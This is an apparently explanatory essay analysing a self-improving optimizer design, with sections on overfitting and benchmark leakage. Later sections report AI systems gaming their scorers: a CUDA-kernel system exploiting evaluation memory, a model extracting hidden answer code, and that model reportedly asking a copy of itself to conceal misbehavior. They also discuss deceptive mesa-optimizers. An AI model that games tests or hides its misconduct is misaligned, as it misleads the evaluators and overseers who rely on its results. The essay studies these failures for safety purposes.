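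where E means the average over many possible samples of problems. The first step holds because the exponential curve bends upwards. The second holds because the largest of M positive numbers is no more than their sum, and e^(tZ) averages e^(t²/2) for a normal error. Taking logarithms and dividing by t gives a limit of (ln M)/t + t/2, which is lowest when t = √(2 ln M). Therefore

average error of the winner ≤ √(2 ln M) standard errors.

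One search that led to Lion tested roughly 25,000 candidates. For that many, the limit is 4.5, and the winner's average error is about 4.1 if the errors are independent.

Suppose every candidate has an expected score of 0.60, and scores vary from problem to problem with a standard deviation of 0.4. With 100 training problems, the standard error is 0.04, so the best of 25,000 candidates would average about 0.76 on those problems. With 10,000 problems, it would average about 0.62. The number of candidates matters much less. A thousand times as many would raise the limit on the best candidate's expected lead over 0.60 only from 4.5 standard errors to 5.8.

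Luck can also look like steady progress. If the candidates are equally good and their errors are independent, the tenth has a 1 in 10 chance of getting the best score so far, the hundredth has a 1 in 100 chance, and so on. Over 25,000 candidates, these chances add up to about ten replacements, which jacobt's loop would count as improvements even though the programs are all equally good.

Real candidates share much of their luck because they are tested on the same problems. If the sample happens to contain many easy problems, every candidate's score rises, and this doesn't affect which one wins. With a correlation of 0.9 between the candidates' errors, the winner's average error falls from 4.1 standard errors to about 1.3.

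An inflated score leads to a bad choice only when it puts a lucky program ahead of a better one. If all the candidates are equally good, picking the luckiest does no harm. We therefore have to check separately whether scores fall on new problems and whether the ranking changes.

### Searches that learn from earlier scores

The calculation above assumes that somebody wrote all the candidates before testing any of them. In jacobt's loop, each candidate can depend on how earlier ones scored, which statisticians call adaptive reuse of the sample. *Rip van Winkle's Razor* (Arora and Zhang, 2021) compares the two cases. If researchers fix t models in advance and test them on N examples, the largest gap grows roughly as √(ln t / N). If they design each model after seeing the earlier results, the gap can grow much faster, as √(t / N).

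*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) shows how this can happen in a machine-learning competition with yes-or-no answers. A contestant submits many random lists of answers, keeps those that score above 50%, and takes their majority vote on each question. Each list kept agrees with the hidden answers slightly more often than chance, and the vote combines these small advantages into a higher score.

With 4,000 questions and 1,000 random lists, we estimate that the best single list would get about 52.6% right and the vote about 61%. On new questions, the vote would get only 50%.

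An optimizer could use the same trick on yes-or-no problems. It would compute 1,000 pseudo-random answers to each problem from the problem's code, then take a vote among the answers that a stored list marks as useful. The list takes 1,000 bits, which lowers the total score by 100 points under jacobt's penalty, counted in bits. On 4,000 training problems, the extra correct answers add about 440 points. If we ignore the penalty for computing steps, the trick raises the total score unless the rest of the code takes more than about 3,400 bits. At the 0.69 points per bit that perfect scorers require, the list alone would lower the score by about 690 points, more than the extra correct answers add.

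The Occam bound still covers this optimizer. If we count only the 1,000 bits of the list, the bound on the gap is 0.29, and the actual gap is 0.11. Adaptive search doesn't invalidate the bound, because it holds for every program in the language at once, and earlier scores can't lead the search to a program outside the language. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) makes the same point about any class of limited complexity. If the sample is large enough to guarantee generalisation for the whole class, it doesn't matter whether the choice was adaptive.

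This protection requires many more problems. For 25,000 candidates fixed in advance, about 660 problems are enough to limit every gap to 0.1 with 95% confidence, while covering all possible 1,000-byte programs takes 277,000.

### Keeping held-out problems useful

The simplest remedy is to use fresh problems. *Dive into Deep Learning* recommends keeping several test sets and, after each round of a competition, turning the old one into a validation set, which people may use to choose settings. At a margin of 0.1, each check of a single program takes about 150 new problems. A program that generates artificial functions can easily supply these, but 150 new protein structures would take a lot of laboratory work.

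Dwork and colleagues instead limit what researchers learn from each test. Their method, Thresholdout, lets researchers use the training data freely but consult the held-out data only through a program. For each candidate, the program compares the averages on the two sets. If they differ by less than a threshold, such as 0.01 plus random noise, the program returns the training average, so the researchers learn only that the two roughly agree. Otherwise, it returns the held-out average with noise added and deducts one unit from a fixed budget. The program stops returning results when the budget runs out.

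The noise keeps any answer from depending much on a single held-out example. Dwork and colleagues prove that the number of safe questions can grow exponentially with the size of the held-out set, as long as few of the questions reveal overfitting.

They also describe a simpler method, SparseValidate, which only answers yes or no and limits the number of times it can report a failure. Suppose a search checks 25,000 candidates and the method allows ten failures. A list of which checks failed records the whole history of answers in about 150 bits. By the union bound, about 5,700 held-out problems are then enough to limit every gap to 0.1. Without the limit on failures, the same argument would require about 870,000 problems.

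Blum and Hardt designed the Ladder for public leaderboards, where contestants see their scores throughout a competition. It gives a contestant a new score only if a submission beats their previous best by a set margin, and otherwise repeats the old score. With a margin of 0.05, a score between 0 and 1 can improve only about 20 times, so the scores returned for 25,000 submissions can be recorded in about 460 bits. Contestants don't get accurate scores for submissions that miss the margin, but a leaderboard only has to show each contestant's best score.

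Blum and Hardt tried a version of the Ladder on 1,785 submissions to a contest run by the company Kaggle. It changed only a few places in the top ten, and the differences were not statistically significant. The contest had shown little overfitting to begin with, so this is evidence that the Ladder does no harm, but not that it helps. In a simulated voting attack, however, the Ladder's scores were only slightly too high, while those from Kaggle's usual method were badly inflated.

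jacobt's loop replaces the current optimizer after any gain, however small. Requiring a gain of at least 0.01 would limit it to 100 replacements. But a margin would not be enough, because the current optimizer receives the source code of the scorer and can run it on as many candidates as time allows. Thresholdout or the Ladder could protect only a second set of problems that the loop has no means of reading.

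### What a sleeping expert would need to know

For years, thousands of research teams tested image classifiers on the same ImageNet pictures and borrowed ideas from whichever did best. Nobody recorded how many models they tried, so we can't put a value of M into a formula. Arora and Zhang instead estimated how much information about the test pictures a published model could contain.

They imagine a referee who fell asleep when the test set was created and has just woken up. The referee knows everything humanity knew about mathematics and machine learning at that moment, but nothing discovered since. A model's description length is the number of bits the referee would need to reproduce its result. The referee can't know anything about the test pictures, so the description must contain everything about the model that the designers could have learned from them.

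Under this rule, "momentum 0.9" is a very short instruction, because momentum was a standard training method before 2012. Batch normalisation, a way of rescaling signals inside a network, came later and may have become popular because it did well on ImageNet, so the description must spell out its formula, which takes about 100 bits. The network's millions of weights take no bits, because the referee can train a new network from random starting weights, as long as most random starts work.

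Arora and Zhang applied this to two well-known classifiers, using 50,000 test pictures. A model's error is the share of pictures whose right label is not among its five best guesses. AlexNet, the network that won the 2012 ImageNet contest, appears to have been designed on earlier data, so they calculated the length both with and without assuming that the referee knows AlexNet.

| | ResNet-152 | DenseNet-264 |
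|---|---|---|
| Measured error | 4.49% | 5.29% |
| Description length if the referee knows AlexNet | 426 bits | 362 bits |
| Description length if the referee doesn't | 729 bits | 741 bits |
| Error limit if the referee knows AlexNet | 7.39% | 8.08% |
| Error limit if the referee doesn't | 8.49% | 9.55% |

These figures are based on one bit per character of English text. At ten bits per word, the highest limit rises to 10.35%. So with 95% confidence, neither model's error rate on new pictures from the same source is much above 10%, even allowing for years of shared testing.

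One weakness is that Arora and Zhang wrote the referee's vocabulary of ten types of network layer and 25 mathematical operations in 2021, when they already knew which ones had proved useful. A list from 2012 would probably have been longer, which would add a few bits to each choice.

The rule could also shorten an optimizer's description. Adam with two changes might take thousands of bits of code, but if Adam was known before anyone collected the training problems, the description only needs to include the changes.

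### Lower scores and changed rankings

The most direct test for overfitting to a benchmark is to build a new one. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues did this for ImageNet and for CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures, in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), following the original procedures closely. According to Arora and Zhang, error rates were up to 10 to 15 percentage points higher on the new pictures. But the order of the models barely changed, and each percentage point gained on the old test corresponded to more than a point on the new one.

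Recht and colleagues found that later models gained more on the new pictures than on the old ones. If repeated testing had caused the drop, we would expect the opposite, because the designers of later models had more earlier results to learn from. Recht and colleagues attributed the drop to the new pictures being slightly harder. Arora and Zhang add that methods older than ImageNet, which could not have been fitted to its test set, suffered a similar drop.

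Kaggle contests allow a cleaner comparison, because the organisers hold back part of the test data for the final ranking. In 2019, Roelofs and other researchers examined about a hundred contests and, as Arora and Zhang report, found little evidence of substantial overfitting. Sculley and colleagues note that rankings on the public part predicted the final rankings remarkably well, even with thousands of teams competing. Blum and Hardt suggest this is because people who use the test only to check whether their latest attempt clearly beats their previous best are already doing much what the Ladder would make them do.

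Results for language models are less reassuring. *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024) compares scores on GSM8k, a public set of school arithmetic problems, with scores on GSM1k, a newly written set in the same style. The largest drop was 8.0 percentage points, from 43.7% to 35.7%, for the model Yi-6B-Chat.

Even so, among 11 of the models with large drops (4.3 to 8.0 points), only Yi-6B-Chat and the model just below it changed places in the ranking. This is weak evidence that rankings are robust. The models' original scores ranged from 32.4% to 82.6%, so drops of similar size could reorder only models with close scores.

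The ImageNet results are encouraging for a selection loop, which depends on the ranking carrying over to new problems, but not for someone who needs to know an optimizer's actual score to decide whether to rely on it.

### When the test problems leak

Language models can do better on old problems if their training data included the problems or even the answers. This is called leakage, and unlike repeated testing, it can spoil a test that people run only once.

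OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) documents a clear case. SWE-bench Verified contains 500 real programming problems from 12 public projects. A model receives a description of a bug and must change the project's code so that it passes hidden tests. The projects' code is public, including the original programmers' fixes.

OpenAI had its GPT-5 model question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about each problem for up to 15 turns. All three could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the problem's text for some problems. Gemini was given only one problem's identification number and produced the line of code the fix added and where it belonged.

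OpenAI also had experienced engineers examine 138 problems that its o3 model did not consistently solve. They found serious faults in 59.4% of them:

- In 35.5%, the tests required particular details of the code, so they rejected other correct solutions.
- In 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description never mentioned.
- The other 5.1% had various faults.

Leakage helps a model more when problems have these faults. One problem's hidden tests require a setting called "edit_only", which the description doesn't clearly specify. While working on this problem, GPT-5.2 recalled from the project's release notes that a later version had added the setting. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible to solve from their descriptions.

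About 82 problems, or 16% of the set, are faulty. If models could pass these only with inside knowledge, a model without it could score at most about 84%. The best published score had already reached 80.9%, so further gains would increasingly come from memorization. OpenAI stopped reporting the scores, and Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page now labels the benchmark "Flawed".

In February 2026, OpenAI recommended a newer test, SWE-bench Pro, in which it had found fewer and milder signs of leakage, but it withdrew the recommendation in July. OpenAI has also used GDPval, for which specialists write problems privately and trained reviewers grade the answers. Private problems are much less likely to enter a model's training data, but developers who choose among many models by their scores on those problems can still pick one that scored well by chance.

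Selecting the best of 25,000 fixed candidates uses less than 15 bits of information about the test, while one leaked answer may contain thousands. Thresholdout and the Ladder limit what people learn from scores, so they can't help once the answers are public. Leakage is also more likely to change rankings, because one model may have seen many of the problems and another only a few.

### How often tuning picks a worse setting

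Selection can lead to a worse choice even when nothing leaks and the new data come from the same source. Schneider, Bischl and Feurer measured how often this happens when people tune the settings of prediction programs in *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (2025). A tuning run tries many groups of settings in turn and keeps the group that scores best on validation data. Overtuning occurs when an earlier leader would have done better on new data than the final choice.

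Schneider and colleagues reanalysed runs from seven large published studies. They left out the 38.5% of runs in which no leader improved on the first settings by at least 0.001 on test data. The remaining runs divided roughly as follows.

| Share of runs | Result on test data |
|---|---|
| 60% | The final choice was as good as any earlier leader |
| 10% | Overtuning lost less than a tenth of the possible gain |
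| 20% | It lost between a tenth and all of the gain |
| 10% | The final choice was worse than the first settings |

The middle two rows may overstate the problem, because Schneider and colleagues compare the final choice with whichever earlier leader did best on a finite test set, and that leader may have done best by chance. The last row doesn't have this bias, because it only compares the final choice with the first. The shares also varied greatly between studies. One showed almost no overtuning, while in two others it affected more than half the runs.

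In one of those two studies, researchers systematically varied the conditions over 14,400 runs, each of which tried 500 random groups of settings. Having 5,000 examples instead of 500 cut the odds of overtuning nearly in half. Repeated cross-validation, which scores each group of settings on many different splits of the data, cut the odds by more than a third compared with a single split. The type of program mattered more, with odds about five times as high for CatBoost, which combines many decision trees, as for a simple linear method.

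Longer searches made overtuning more likely, but the effect levelled off. The limit on the winner's luck also rises slowly, from 2.8 standard errors for 50 candidates to only 3.5 for 500. Stopping the search early helped only a little, and it can prevent the search from finding a better setting. A larger set of training problems would probably protect jacobt's loop better than a shorter search.

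## Programs that score well without solving the problem

A larger set of training problems makes an optimizer less likely to win by luck, but it doesn't protect against a faulty scorer. If the scorer gives full marks for something other than a solution, an optimizer can earn those marks on every problem, old or new. The subset-sum scorer that never checks for repeated items has a small fault of this kind. *Yet another safe oracle AI proposal* considers a worse fault in the machine that does the scoring.

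### A fault in the scoring machine

jacobt supposes that the system records a wrong score whenever an optimizer accesses the computer's memory in a certain pattern. An optimizer that did this by chance would get a high grade and replace the current one. jacobt didn't think this especially dangerous, since the result would only be a program that performs odd memory accesses.

The post then describes an optimizer that exploits the cause of the fault. An instruction such as "do whatever makes the score variable a high number" may take fewer bits than a long, specific pattern of memory accesses. In that case, the length penalty, which is meant to reward general methods over collections of tricks, would favor a general method of cheating.

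Suppose there are 10,000 training problems of 50 kinds, and the code subtracts 0.1 points per bit. The lengths below are illustrative, and the grades exclude the penalty for computing steps.

| Program | Length | Average score | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| A separate honest method for each kind | 75,000 bits | 1.00 | 0.25 |
| One general honest method | 8,000 bits | 0.90 | 0.82 |
| A separate exploit for each kind | 15,000 bits | 1.00 | 0.85 |
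| One general exploit | 500 bits | 1.00 | 0.995 |

The general exploit also gets the best guarantee. By the Occam bound for perfect scorers, with 95% confidence, its expected score on new problems is at least 0.965. This is correct, because the same machine would grade the new problems and make the same mistake. We can write the whole shortfall as

training score − true quality on new problems = generalisation gap + scorer error,

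where the scorer error is the expected score minus the score that a faultless scorer would give on average. Held-out problems graded by the same faulty scorer measure only the generalisation gap, however many there are.

jacobt's remedy was to disconnect the machine from the internet until the optimizer had produced its answer. At worst, the post argues, people would then get a bad answer. That is an argument about safety. It offers little comfort to somebody who wanted a good answer and has a score near 1 telling them they got one.

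### Speed-ups that came from the test

In February 2025, the Japanese company Sakana AI announced a system much like jacobt's loop, but without the self-improvement. Lange, Prasad and colleagues (2025) describe it in *The AI CUDA Engineer*. Language models wrote and repeatedly improved CUDA kernels, small programs that do calculations on Nvidia's graphics chips. The scorer checked that each kernel gave the right result and measured its speed against PyTorch, a standard software library. The paper reports a median speed-up of 1.34 times over 250 tasks, and up to 381 times on one operation.

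According to the newsletter Import AI (2025), a Twitter user who examined some of the kernels found that part of the success was bogus. In a statement quoted in *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains*, Sakana AI then admitted that the system had found a memory exploit in the evaluation code, which let it avoid the correctness check in a number of cases. The company apologised and said it had made the evaluation more robust. jacobt's hypothetical fault also involved memory.

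The exploit was not unusually ingenious. Scaling Intelligence Lab's *KernelBench v0.1* lists common ways of cheating on KernelBench, the set of problems that Sakana AI used. One is to submit a kernel that does nothing, which passes because of how the evaluation code reuses memory. Another is to write a real kernel but never call it, and let existing library code do the computation.

Some of the problems were faulty too. *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization* (Lange, Sun and colleagues, 2025) reports that a new version of the system achieved an average speed-up of 3.13 times on 200 KernelBench problems. Excluding nearly 90 problems with faults, such as outputs that barely changed with the inputs, reduced the average to 1.49. This was a new experiment, so it doesn't show how much of the original result was false.

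The paper includes the code for two of the suspicious kernels. One ran 124 times faster than PyTorch on a problem that includes a softmax, an operation that turns a list of numbers into shares adding up to 1. Here the list has only one number, so its share is always 1, and the kernel had that 1 written into it. This is correct for the problem as posed but would be wrong for any longer list.

The other kernel ran 51 times faster at multiplying by a diagonal matrix, a table of numbers that is zero everywhere except along one diagonal. It was faster because it took advantage of the zeros, which the PyTorch version did not do. We would call this a real improvement, though an easy one, so the 1.49 figure may leave out some real gains along with the false ones.

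### When the estimate depends on how cheating counts

METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI models, had the same difficulty with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR measures a model's time horizon, the length of software task the model completes half the time, with length measured by how long a skilled person takes. It defines cheating as trying to score by exploiting faults in the test environment or using a forbidden strategy. GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest detected cheating rate of any public model METR had tested on its standard set-up. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer.

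| Treatment of detected cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the reliable range of the tasks |

METR does not regard any of these estimates as a robust measurement. Its standard method counts cheating as failure, which may be too harsh because a model that cheated might have been able to solve the task honestly. Leaving out the attempts that involved cheating removes all the data for several of the long tasks that matter most. Counting them as successes measures how well the model can pass the test, even by cheating. The lowest estimate could still be too high if METR missed some of the cheating.

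Based partly on other benchmark results from OpenAI, METR judged that the model was not far ahead of its rivals. Counting every passing answer as a success would have made the model look far ahead.

Other recent tests suggest that such faults are common. *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops* (Zhong, Segal and colleagues, 2026) found that leading models, given only the task description, could cheat on 323 of 1,968 tasks (16%) from five benchmarks. *EvilGenie* (2025), a benchmark built to study such behavior, reports explicit cheating by two of the three coding agents it tested, OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code.

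Longer searches seem to make the problem worse. *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents* had agents improve programs using a public set of tests and held back a more realistic set. On KernelBench, 73.8% of the optimizations raised scores on the public tests but not on the held-back ones. On ALE-Bench, a set of algorithm-design problems, the share was 46.8%. Between 10 and 100 steps of optimization, the share rose from 26.4% to 57.8%.

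Here the held-back tests did expose the problem, because they differed from the public ones and were closer to what the researchers wanted. But these percentages probably include some ordinary overfitting, which can happen even when the scorer has no faults.

### The objection about hidden aims

An optimizer might also solve the sample problems properly, but for a reason that won't always lead it to solve new ones. One commenter under the 2012 post imagined starting the loop with a crude simulation of a human brain that wanted to take over the world and knew how the experiment worked. It could do well on every sample problem because doing well would keep it in use. We could then learn nothing from its scores about what it would do once it had more freedom.

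jacobt replied that nobody should start with such a program. The first optimizer should be one that people had written to do well on the sample problems, with no drives concerning the outside world, "like most machine learning techniques". The commenter answered that most machine-learning techniques of the time could not drive that kind of self-improvement, so whatever did drive it would look quite different.

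The same commenter thought that a search might produce such a program even from a harmless start, because it seemed easier to write one program with a general ability to model things and pursue goals than to build in many specific behaviors, especially under a penalty for length. Another commenter pointed out that evolution selected our ancestors only for leaving descendants, yet people pursue many other things. jacobt conceded that there might be some "goal drift" towards programs whose other goals happened to make them good optimizers, but noted that the goal of just solving the problems is simple and also works.

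jacobt's main defence was that the selection is short-sighted. A new optimizer has to score better immediately, so the loop can't favor a program for a plan that pays off later. jacobt had also argued that harmful behavior would make a program longer without raising its score.

The defence works against an aim that is merely added on. Suppose a good optimizer contains an extra 200 bits of code that do nothing until some later date. Removing them raises the total score by 20 points, so the shorter program wins. The penalty for computing steps also helps. An optimizer that spends 1,000 steps on each problem working out whether it is being tested loses 0.001 points per problem at the rate in jacobt's example.

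But with 10,000 training problems, the 200 bits lower the grade by only 0.002, so an optimizer with a hidden aim would get a higher grade than one without it if it solved just 0.3% more of the problems. Also, the penalty can remove the aim only if the search finds a version of the optimizer without it, and in jacobt's loop the current optimizer does the searching.

A short-sighted selection process can produce programs that plan ahead, just as evolution, which doesn't plan, produced animals that do. jacobt offered a thought experiment about a person in a room who is rewarded only for solving problems. One of the problems is to design a successor, and the person will die before the successor exists. jacobt argued that such a person would have no reason to give the successor any aim other than solving problems. He admitted that this "seems circular", because it assumes that the first person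 cares only about the reward, but thought the argument avoided circularity because humans wrote the first optimizer.

### Whether the simplest program would have another aim

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019) made this objection more precise. It calls a learned model that is itself an optimizer a mesa-optimizer, and distinguishes the objective that the training process optimizes from the objective that the model pursues. The worrying case is deceptive alignment, in which a model pursues the training objective only as a means to some other end. In the section *Conditions for Mesa-Optimization*, Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues deliberately offer theoretical considerations about which tasks and training methods would produce mesa-optimizers. In jacobt's design, the selected program is meant to be an optimizer from the start, so the open question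 is what it optimizes.

A later post, *Are minimal circuits deceptive?*, sets out why a preference for short programs might make matters worse:

- Some very short programs are powerful optimizers with simple goals, and the shortest program that solves a hard enough task is probably one of them.
- Many such programs would benefit from being selected, so they would do well in training whatever their goals were.
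- Most simple goals are not the one we want, so the shortest program probably has a different one.

Much depends on how many bits it takes to specify the intended goal. In jacobt's design it should take very few, because each problem comes with its own scorer and the optimizer only needs code to search for an answer that the scorer rates highly. A program with another goal needs code for that goal, and it must also work out that solving the problems serves it. This seems to us a fairly good defense of jacobt's design. It is weaker if powerful programs of this kind would do that reasoning anyway, since it would then take no extra code.

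The post is about whether a penalty on computing time would help. A deceptive program has to keep checking whether it is still in training, which takes time, so the fastest program might be honest. The post measures speed by the size of a circuit, a fixed arrangement of logic gates, and argues that even the smallest circuit for a task may be deceptive.

The argument relies on tasks that require the program to learn something, such as "classify this image according to these examples". The fastest way to handle many such tasks may be to search for a small model that fits the examples and then run it. The time penalty applies to the search and the model together, so the search will use whichever model is quickest to find, which may not be the quickest to run. If the models that are easy to find are deceptive on even one task, the whole circuit will behave deceptively on that task.

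Commenters raised two good objections. One asked why the smallest circuit would search at all, since building in the result of the search would be faster. The author replied that with enough different tasks, storing all the results would take more room than a procedure for learning them. The other commenter noticed that the proof uses no facts about deception and would work for any property of a program. The proof shows that deception can pass from a learned model to the circuit that found it, but gives no reason to think that the deception exists in the first place.

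Two of the uses for jacobt's design in the 2012 post are writing software and finding a program that predicts a set of data. In both, the optimizer's answers would be programs, so the argument applies to them. Even an optimizer whose only aim is a high score could return a program with a different aim, if that program did well on the data.

### Ability that carries over without the goal

These arguments are hard to test directly, but small experiments show a simpler failure, in which a program keeps its skill on new problems but uses it for the wrong purpose. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) describes agents trained on video games with computer-generated levels. In CoinRun, the agent is rewarded only for reaching a coin, and has to get past obstacles and enemies to do so. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end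 of the level. When the researchers put it elsewhere, the agent still avoided the obstacles skilfully, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end.

They found the same pattern in three other games:

| Training | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Cheese always in the top right corner of a maze | Cheese anywhere | The agent went to the top right corner |
| Reward is a yellow line | A red line and a yellow gem | The agent usually went to the gem (89% of 102 counted trials) |
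| Keys open rewarded chests, with twice as many chests as keys | Twice as many keys as chests | The agent collected all the keys before opening the remaining chests |

The yellow gem is a weaker example than the coin, because the agent could go by either colour or shape and fit the training data equally well.

The scorers worked correctly in all of these games, so this failure is easier to detect than an exploit. New levels with the coin at the end would not reveal it, but the ordinary scorer would give a low score on levels with the coin elsewhere. The difficulty is knowing which feature to change. The levels already varied a great deal in layout, and the agents learned from this how to deal with obstacles but not what to look for.

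A little variety in the coin's position during training helped a lot. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels, the agents became much more likely to go for it. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that spreading the coins over the rightmost 20% of each level was enough for an agent to find them anywhere. The maze required more variety, and agents kept relying on location until the cheese could appear in quite a large region.

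A length penalty could easily make this failure more likely, since "go right" is probably a shorter instruction than "find the coin". If the two always score the same in training, jacobt's rule selects the shorter one. With 10,000 training levels and randomly placed coins in 2% of them, an agent that misses half of those coins loses 100 points. The rule would then select the coin-seeking agent if its code is at most 1,000 bits longer.

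An agent may also be able to correct itself. *CoinRun* (2023) describes one that kept learning on the new levels without any reward information and went back for the coin where a standard agent stayed stuck.

These agents are tiny, and nobody thinks they were hiding anything. The cheating of 2025 and 2026 may be the same problem on a larger scale. If passing the tests and solving the task nearly always went together in training, a model could have learned to aim to pass the tests rather than to solve the task. METR's observations fit this explanation but don't establish it, because the wording of the instructions can also affect how often a model cheats.

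The 2012 objection involved a capable program that knows the set-up, which was hypothetical then but no longer is. METR found that GPT-5.6 Sol showed considerable awareness of its situation and reasoned about the test environment. OpenAI also told METR of incidents in which the model tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehavior. This is not evidence of a long-term plan.

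### Checks that can reveal the difference

The simplest check is a second scorer built in a different way. In jacobt's design, the answer is a string of text, so somebody could copy it to another computer and score it there. That would expose the memory exploit, because the optimizer would no longer be running on the machine that grades it. To catch the fault in the subset-sum scorer, whose code accepts repeated items on any machine, somebody would have to write a new scorer from the definition of the problem, preferably without seeing the old one.

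Lange and colleagues built a stricter scorer for kernels that varied the starting conditions and input shapes and measured time in several ways. On shapes that the search had not used, kernels for two simple operations lost some of their speed advantage, while a kernel for a more complex operation kept it. The kernels for the simple operations were correct but too specialised, so a second scorer can catch overfitting as well as cheating.

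They also used language models to look for errors before running a kernel. The three checkers were right between 73% and 82% of the time, on sets where guessing would be right half the time. This avoided a lot of wasted testing, but the checkers are far too inaccurate for a final check. A checker that is 80% accurate on faulty programs passes one in five of them, so a search that produces thousands of candidates will find many faulty ones that pass.

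The loop has to select programs without using the second scorer. If it uses both scorers, it will favor programs that exploit flaws in both, which is harder than exploiting one, but possible. Sakana AI said that its system had found other exploits in the benchmark's tasks besides the memory exploit.

People can also read the answers. In *Improving Efficiency of GPU Kernel Optimization Agents using a Domain-Specific Language* (2026), researchers reviewed kernels from Sakana AI's archive of about 30,000 to make a fair comparison with it. They started with the fastest supposedly correct kernel for each of 59 problems. If it gamed the test or merely called PyTorch, they rejected it and reviewed the next fastest. Starting with the best scores makes sense because a successful exploit will usually be near the top.

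Inspectors need a random sample of a finished optimizer's answers to estimate how often it cheats. If they examine 300 answers and find no fakes, they can be 95% confident that at most 1% of its answers are fake. If they would recognise only half of the fakes in a sample, the limit is 2%.

Readers can reject some speed claims without looking at the code. A chip can move only so much data per second, so a kernel that appears to finish before it could have read its input has not done the calculation. Scaling Intelligence Lab gives a guideline for checking whether a claimed speed is plausible.

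A stronger check would be to search for failures deliberately. *Aligning a toy model of optimization* imagines a perfect search procedure that can find the best program for any purpose. A commenter worried that the program it found might have aims of its own. The author replied that the same procedure could look for an input that makes the program behave badly, and another commenter added that people could refuse to run the program if such an input existed. For jacobt's system, this would mean searching for problems on which an answer gets full marks from the usual scorer but fails the second one. The first commenter doubted that anyone could write a test that recognizes bad behavior on every input, particularly if the program behaved differently when it detected a test.

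METR found it reassuring that GPT-5.6 Sol's misbehavior was obvious enough for people to catch. It says it could become more worried if later models appeared to misbehave much less, because those models might only have learned to avoid detection.

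## Using the optimizer to improve itself

jacobt's loop depends on its optimizer doing well on one problem above all, which is to design a better optimizer. *Yet another safe oracle AI proposal* argues that an optimizer with a high score on the sample problems should be good at this one too, especially if the sample includes some problems about improving programs. The new version would then be better at the next improvement, and so on "up to a very high limit".

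Using the optimizer to improve itself requires more than the guarantees in earlier sections, which concern average performance over many new problems. An optimizer with an expected score of 0.99 could score zero on any problem that comes up less than once in a hundred draws. The problem of designing an optimizer is also not drawn at random from the training source, and it may not resemble any of the other problems. Training the optimizer to improve small programs would help, but a program that sorts lists is much simpler to improve than one that must handle every kind of problem.

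### The cost of scoring one candidate

Scoring a candidate optimizer can take far more computation than scoring an answer to a subset-sum problem, which only requires adding up a few numbers. The system has to run the candidate on every training problem, and at jacobt's starting penalty, each run can take up to a million steps. With 1,000 training problems, scoring one candidate can take up to a billion steps, and scoring 10,000 candidates can take up to 10 trillion.

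The current optimizer starts with a limit of one million steps for the whole search. If its own tests of candidates count towards that limit, it may run out of steps before testing any candidate on a second problem. The limit doubles after each failure, so after ten failures in a row it would allow one full test, and after 24 it would allow all 10,000.

A computer that performs a billion steps per second would finish 10 trillion steps in less than three hours. But many useful problems take far more than a million steps. Training problems in the search that produced Lion took up to 20 minutes each on one chip, and at that rate 10 million runs would take about 380 years of chip time. Including program-improvement problems in the sample, as jacobt recommends, adds still more computing time, because a candidate has to test programs of its own to solve them.

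When jacobt first sketched the design in a comment, another commenter objected that the computation required would force the optimizer to use substitute scores. A chess program's goal, for example, is to win, but it usually can't calculate to the end of the game. It may instead aim for an advantage in pieces a few moves ahead, which wins more games in limited time than trying to calculate a win. The commenter worried that an optimizer with a substitute goal would no longer pursue the goal its designers had set.

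jacobt agreed that the cost was a difficulty. The optimizer could have more time, jacobt suggested, or it could read the scorer's code and work out what would score well without running it. At worst, the loop would fail to find improvements in the time allowed.

We think the reply is partly right. The full scorer still determines whether a new optimizer replaces the old one, so a poor substitute mostly wastes time. But the substitute also determines which candidates reach the full scorer, so the search may miss good optimizers that score badly on the substitute. Reading the code is less promising, because the code shows how the grade is calculated but not whether a complicated program will solve a hard problem.

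### Searches with guarantees

jacobt argued under the post that if a better optimizer exists, the current one will eventually find it, "at least through brute force search". Levin search, which dates from 1973, is a brute-force method with a precise guarantee. It works on problems whose answers a computer can check quickly, as jacobt's design requires. It runs all possible programs side by side and gives shorter ones more of the running time. If a program of K bits gets a share of 2^(−K), and it needs t steps to find the answer, the whole search takes at most about

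t × 2^K steps.

Jürgen Schmidhuber points out in *Bias-Optimal Incremental Problem Solving* that the factor multiplying t doesn't grow with the size of the problem but may be huge. For a 40-bit program it is about a trillion. For a 1,000-byte optimizer it is about 10^2408, so the guarantee has no practical value. A later method by Marcus Hutter also searches for proofs that programs are correct and fast. This greatly reduces the multiplying factor but adds a fixed amount of running time that may be just as bad.

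Schmidhuber's Optimal Ordered Problem Solver (OOPS) tries to shorten its search by learning from earlier problems. It takes problems in order and stores every program that succeeds. On each new problem, it spends half its time extending its latest program and half looking for a new program that solves all the problems so far. New programs can call or copy the stored ones. They can also change how likely the search is to try each further instruction, so OOPS can modify part of its own search.

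If a program that solves the problem has probability P and needs t steps, OOPS finds a solution within about 8t/P steps. An ideal search that divided its time strictly by probability would need up to t/P. Splitting the time, repeatedly doubling the time limit, and undoing the effects of failed programs each add a factor of two. The 8 is small, but 1/P can be as large as the factor in Levin search. OOPS therefore gains only if the stored programs make the next solution more probable, which isn't guaranteed.

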